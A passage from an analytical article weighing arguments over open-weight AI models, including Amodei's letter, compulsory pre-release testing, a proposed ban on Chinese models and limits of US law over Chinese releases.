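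Each side's position suits its business, though that doesn't settle whether its arguments are right. Nvidia sells chips, Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell computing, and Meta sells advertising. OpenAI sells access to closed models but has also published open ones. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones, and limits on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. Compulsory tests would cost Anthropic little extra because it already tests its models. But Amodei argued against a ban on Chinese models, which would also have helped Anthropic.

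Amodei makes a sound argument against banning American businesses from using Chinese models. Criminals would download the models anyway, so a ban would mostly protect American AI companies from competition.

The letter's point about defenders is strongest for software. Hugging Face used an open model against an attack when closed models refused to help, and a company that finds a flaw in its own systems can often repair it within days. The point is weaker for biology because, as Amodei notes, someone could quickly use instructions for spreading a virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Amodei gives no measurements of how much current models help either side, and says that tests should settle the question. DeepSeek's decision to assess each danger separately makes sense because openness may help defenders in one area and attackers in another.

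The signers also compare open weights to open-source software, where outsiders find and fix flaws. Outsiders have learned a lot from open models, including most of what they know about tampering. But fixing a flaw doesn't change the copies that criminals already have. For the same reason, the signers' call for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" is better suited to a product that its maker can recall than to published weights.

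Compulsory testing addresses this problem because it happens before publication, but a dangerous open-weight model could pass if it were tested only with its refusals in place. Testing would also cost small companies a larger share of their income, though Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies. It recommends basing regulation on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone.

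An American testing law would have limited power over Moonshot or DeepSeek, which can publish weights from China. Cheung and Wang write that the US government currently has no legal tool for controlling published weights. The Biden administration's rule on exporting AI models did not cover published weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before it took effect. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because they would endanger it too. Until governments agree on global testing, the main checks on Chinese releases are Chinese regulators and the companies' own policies.
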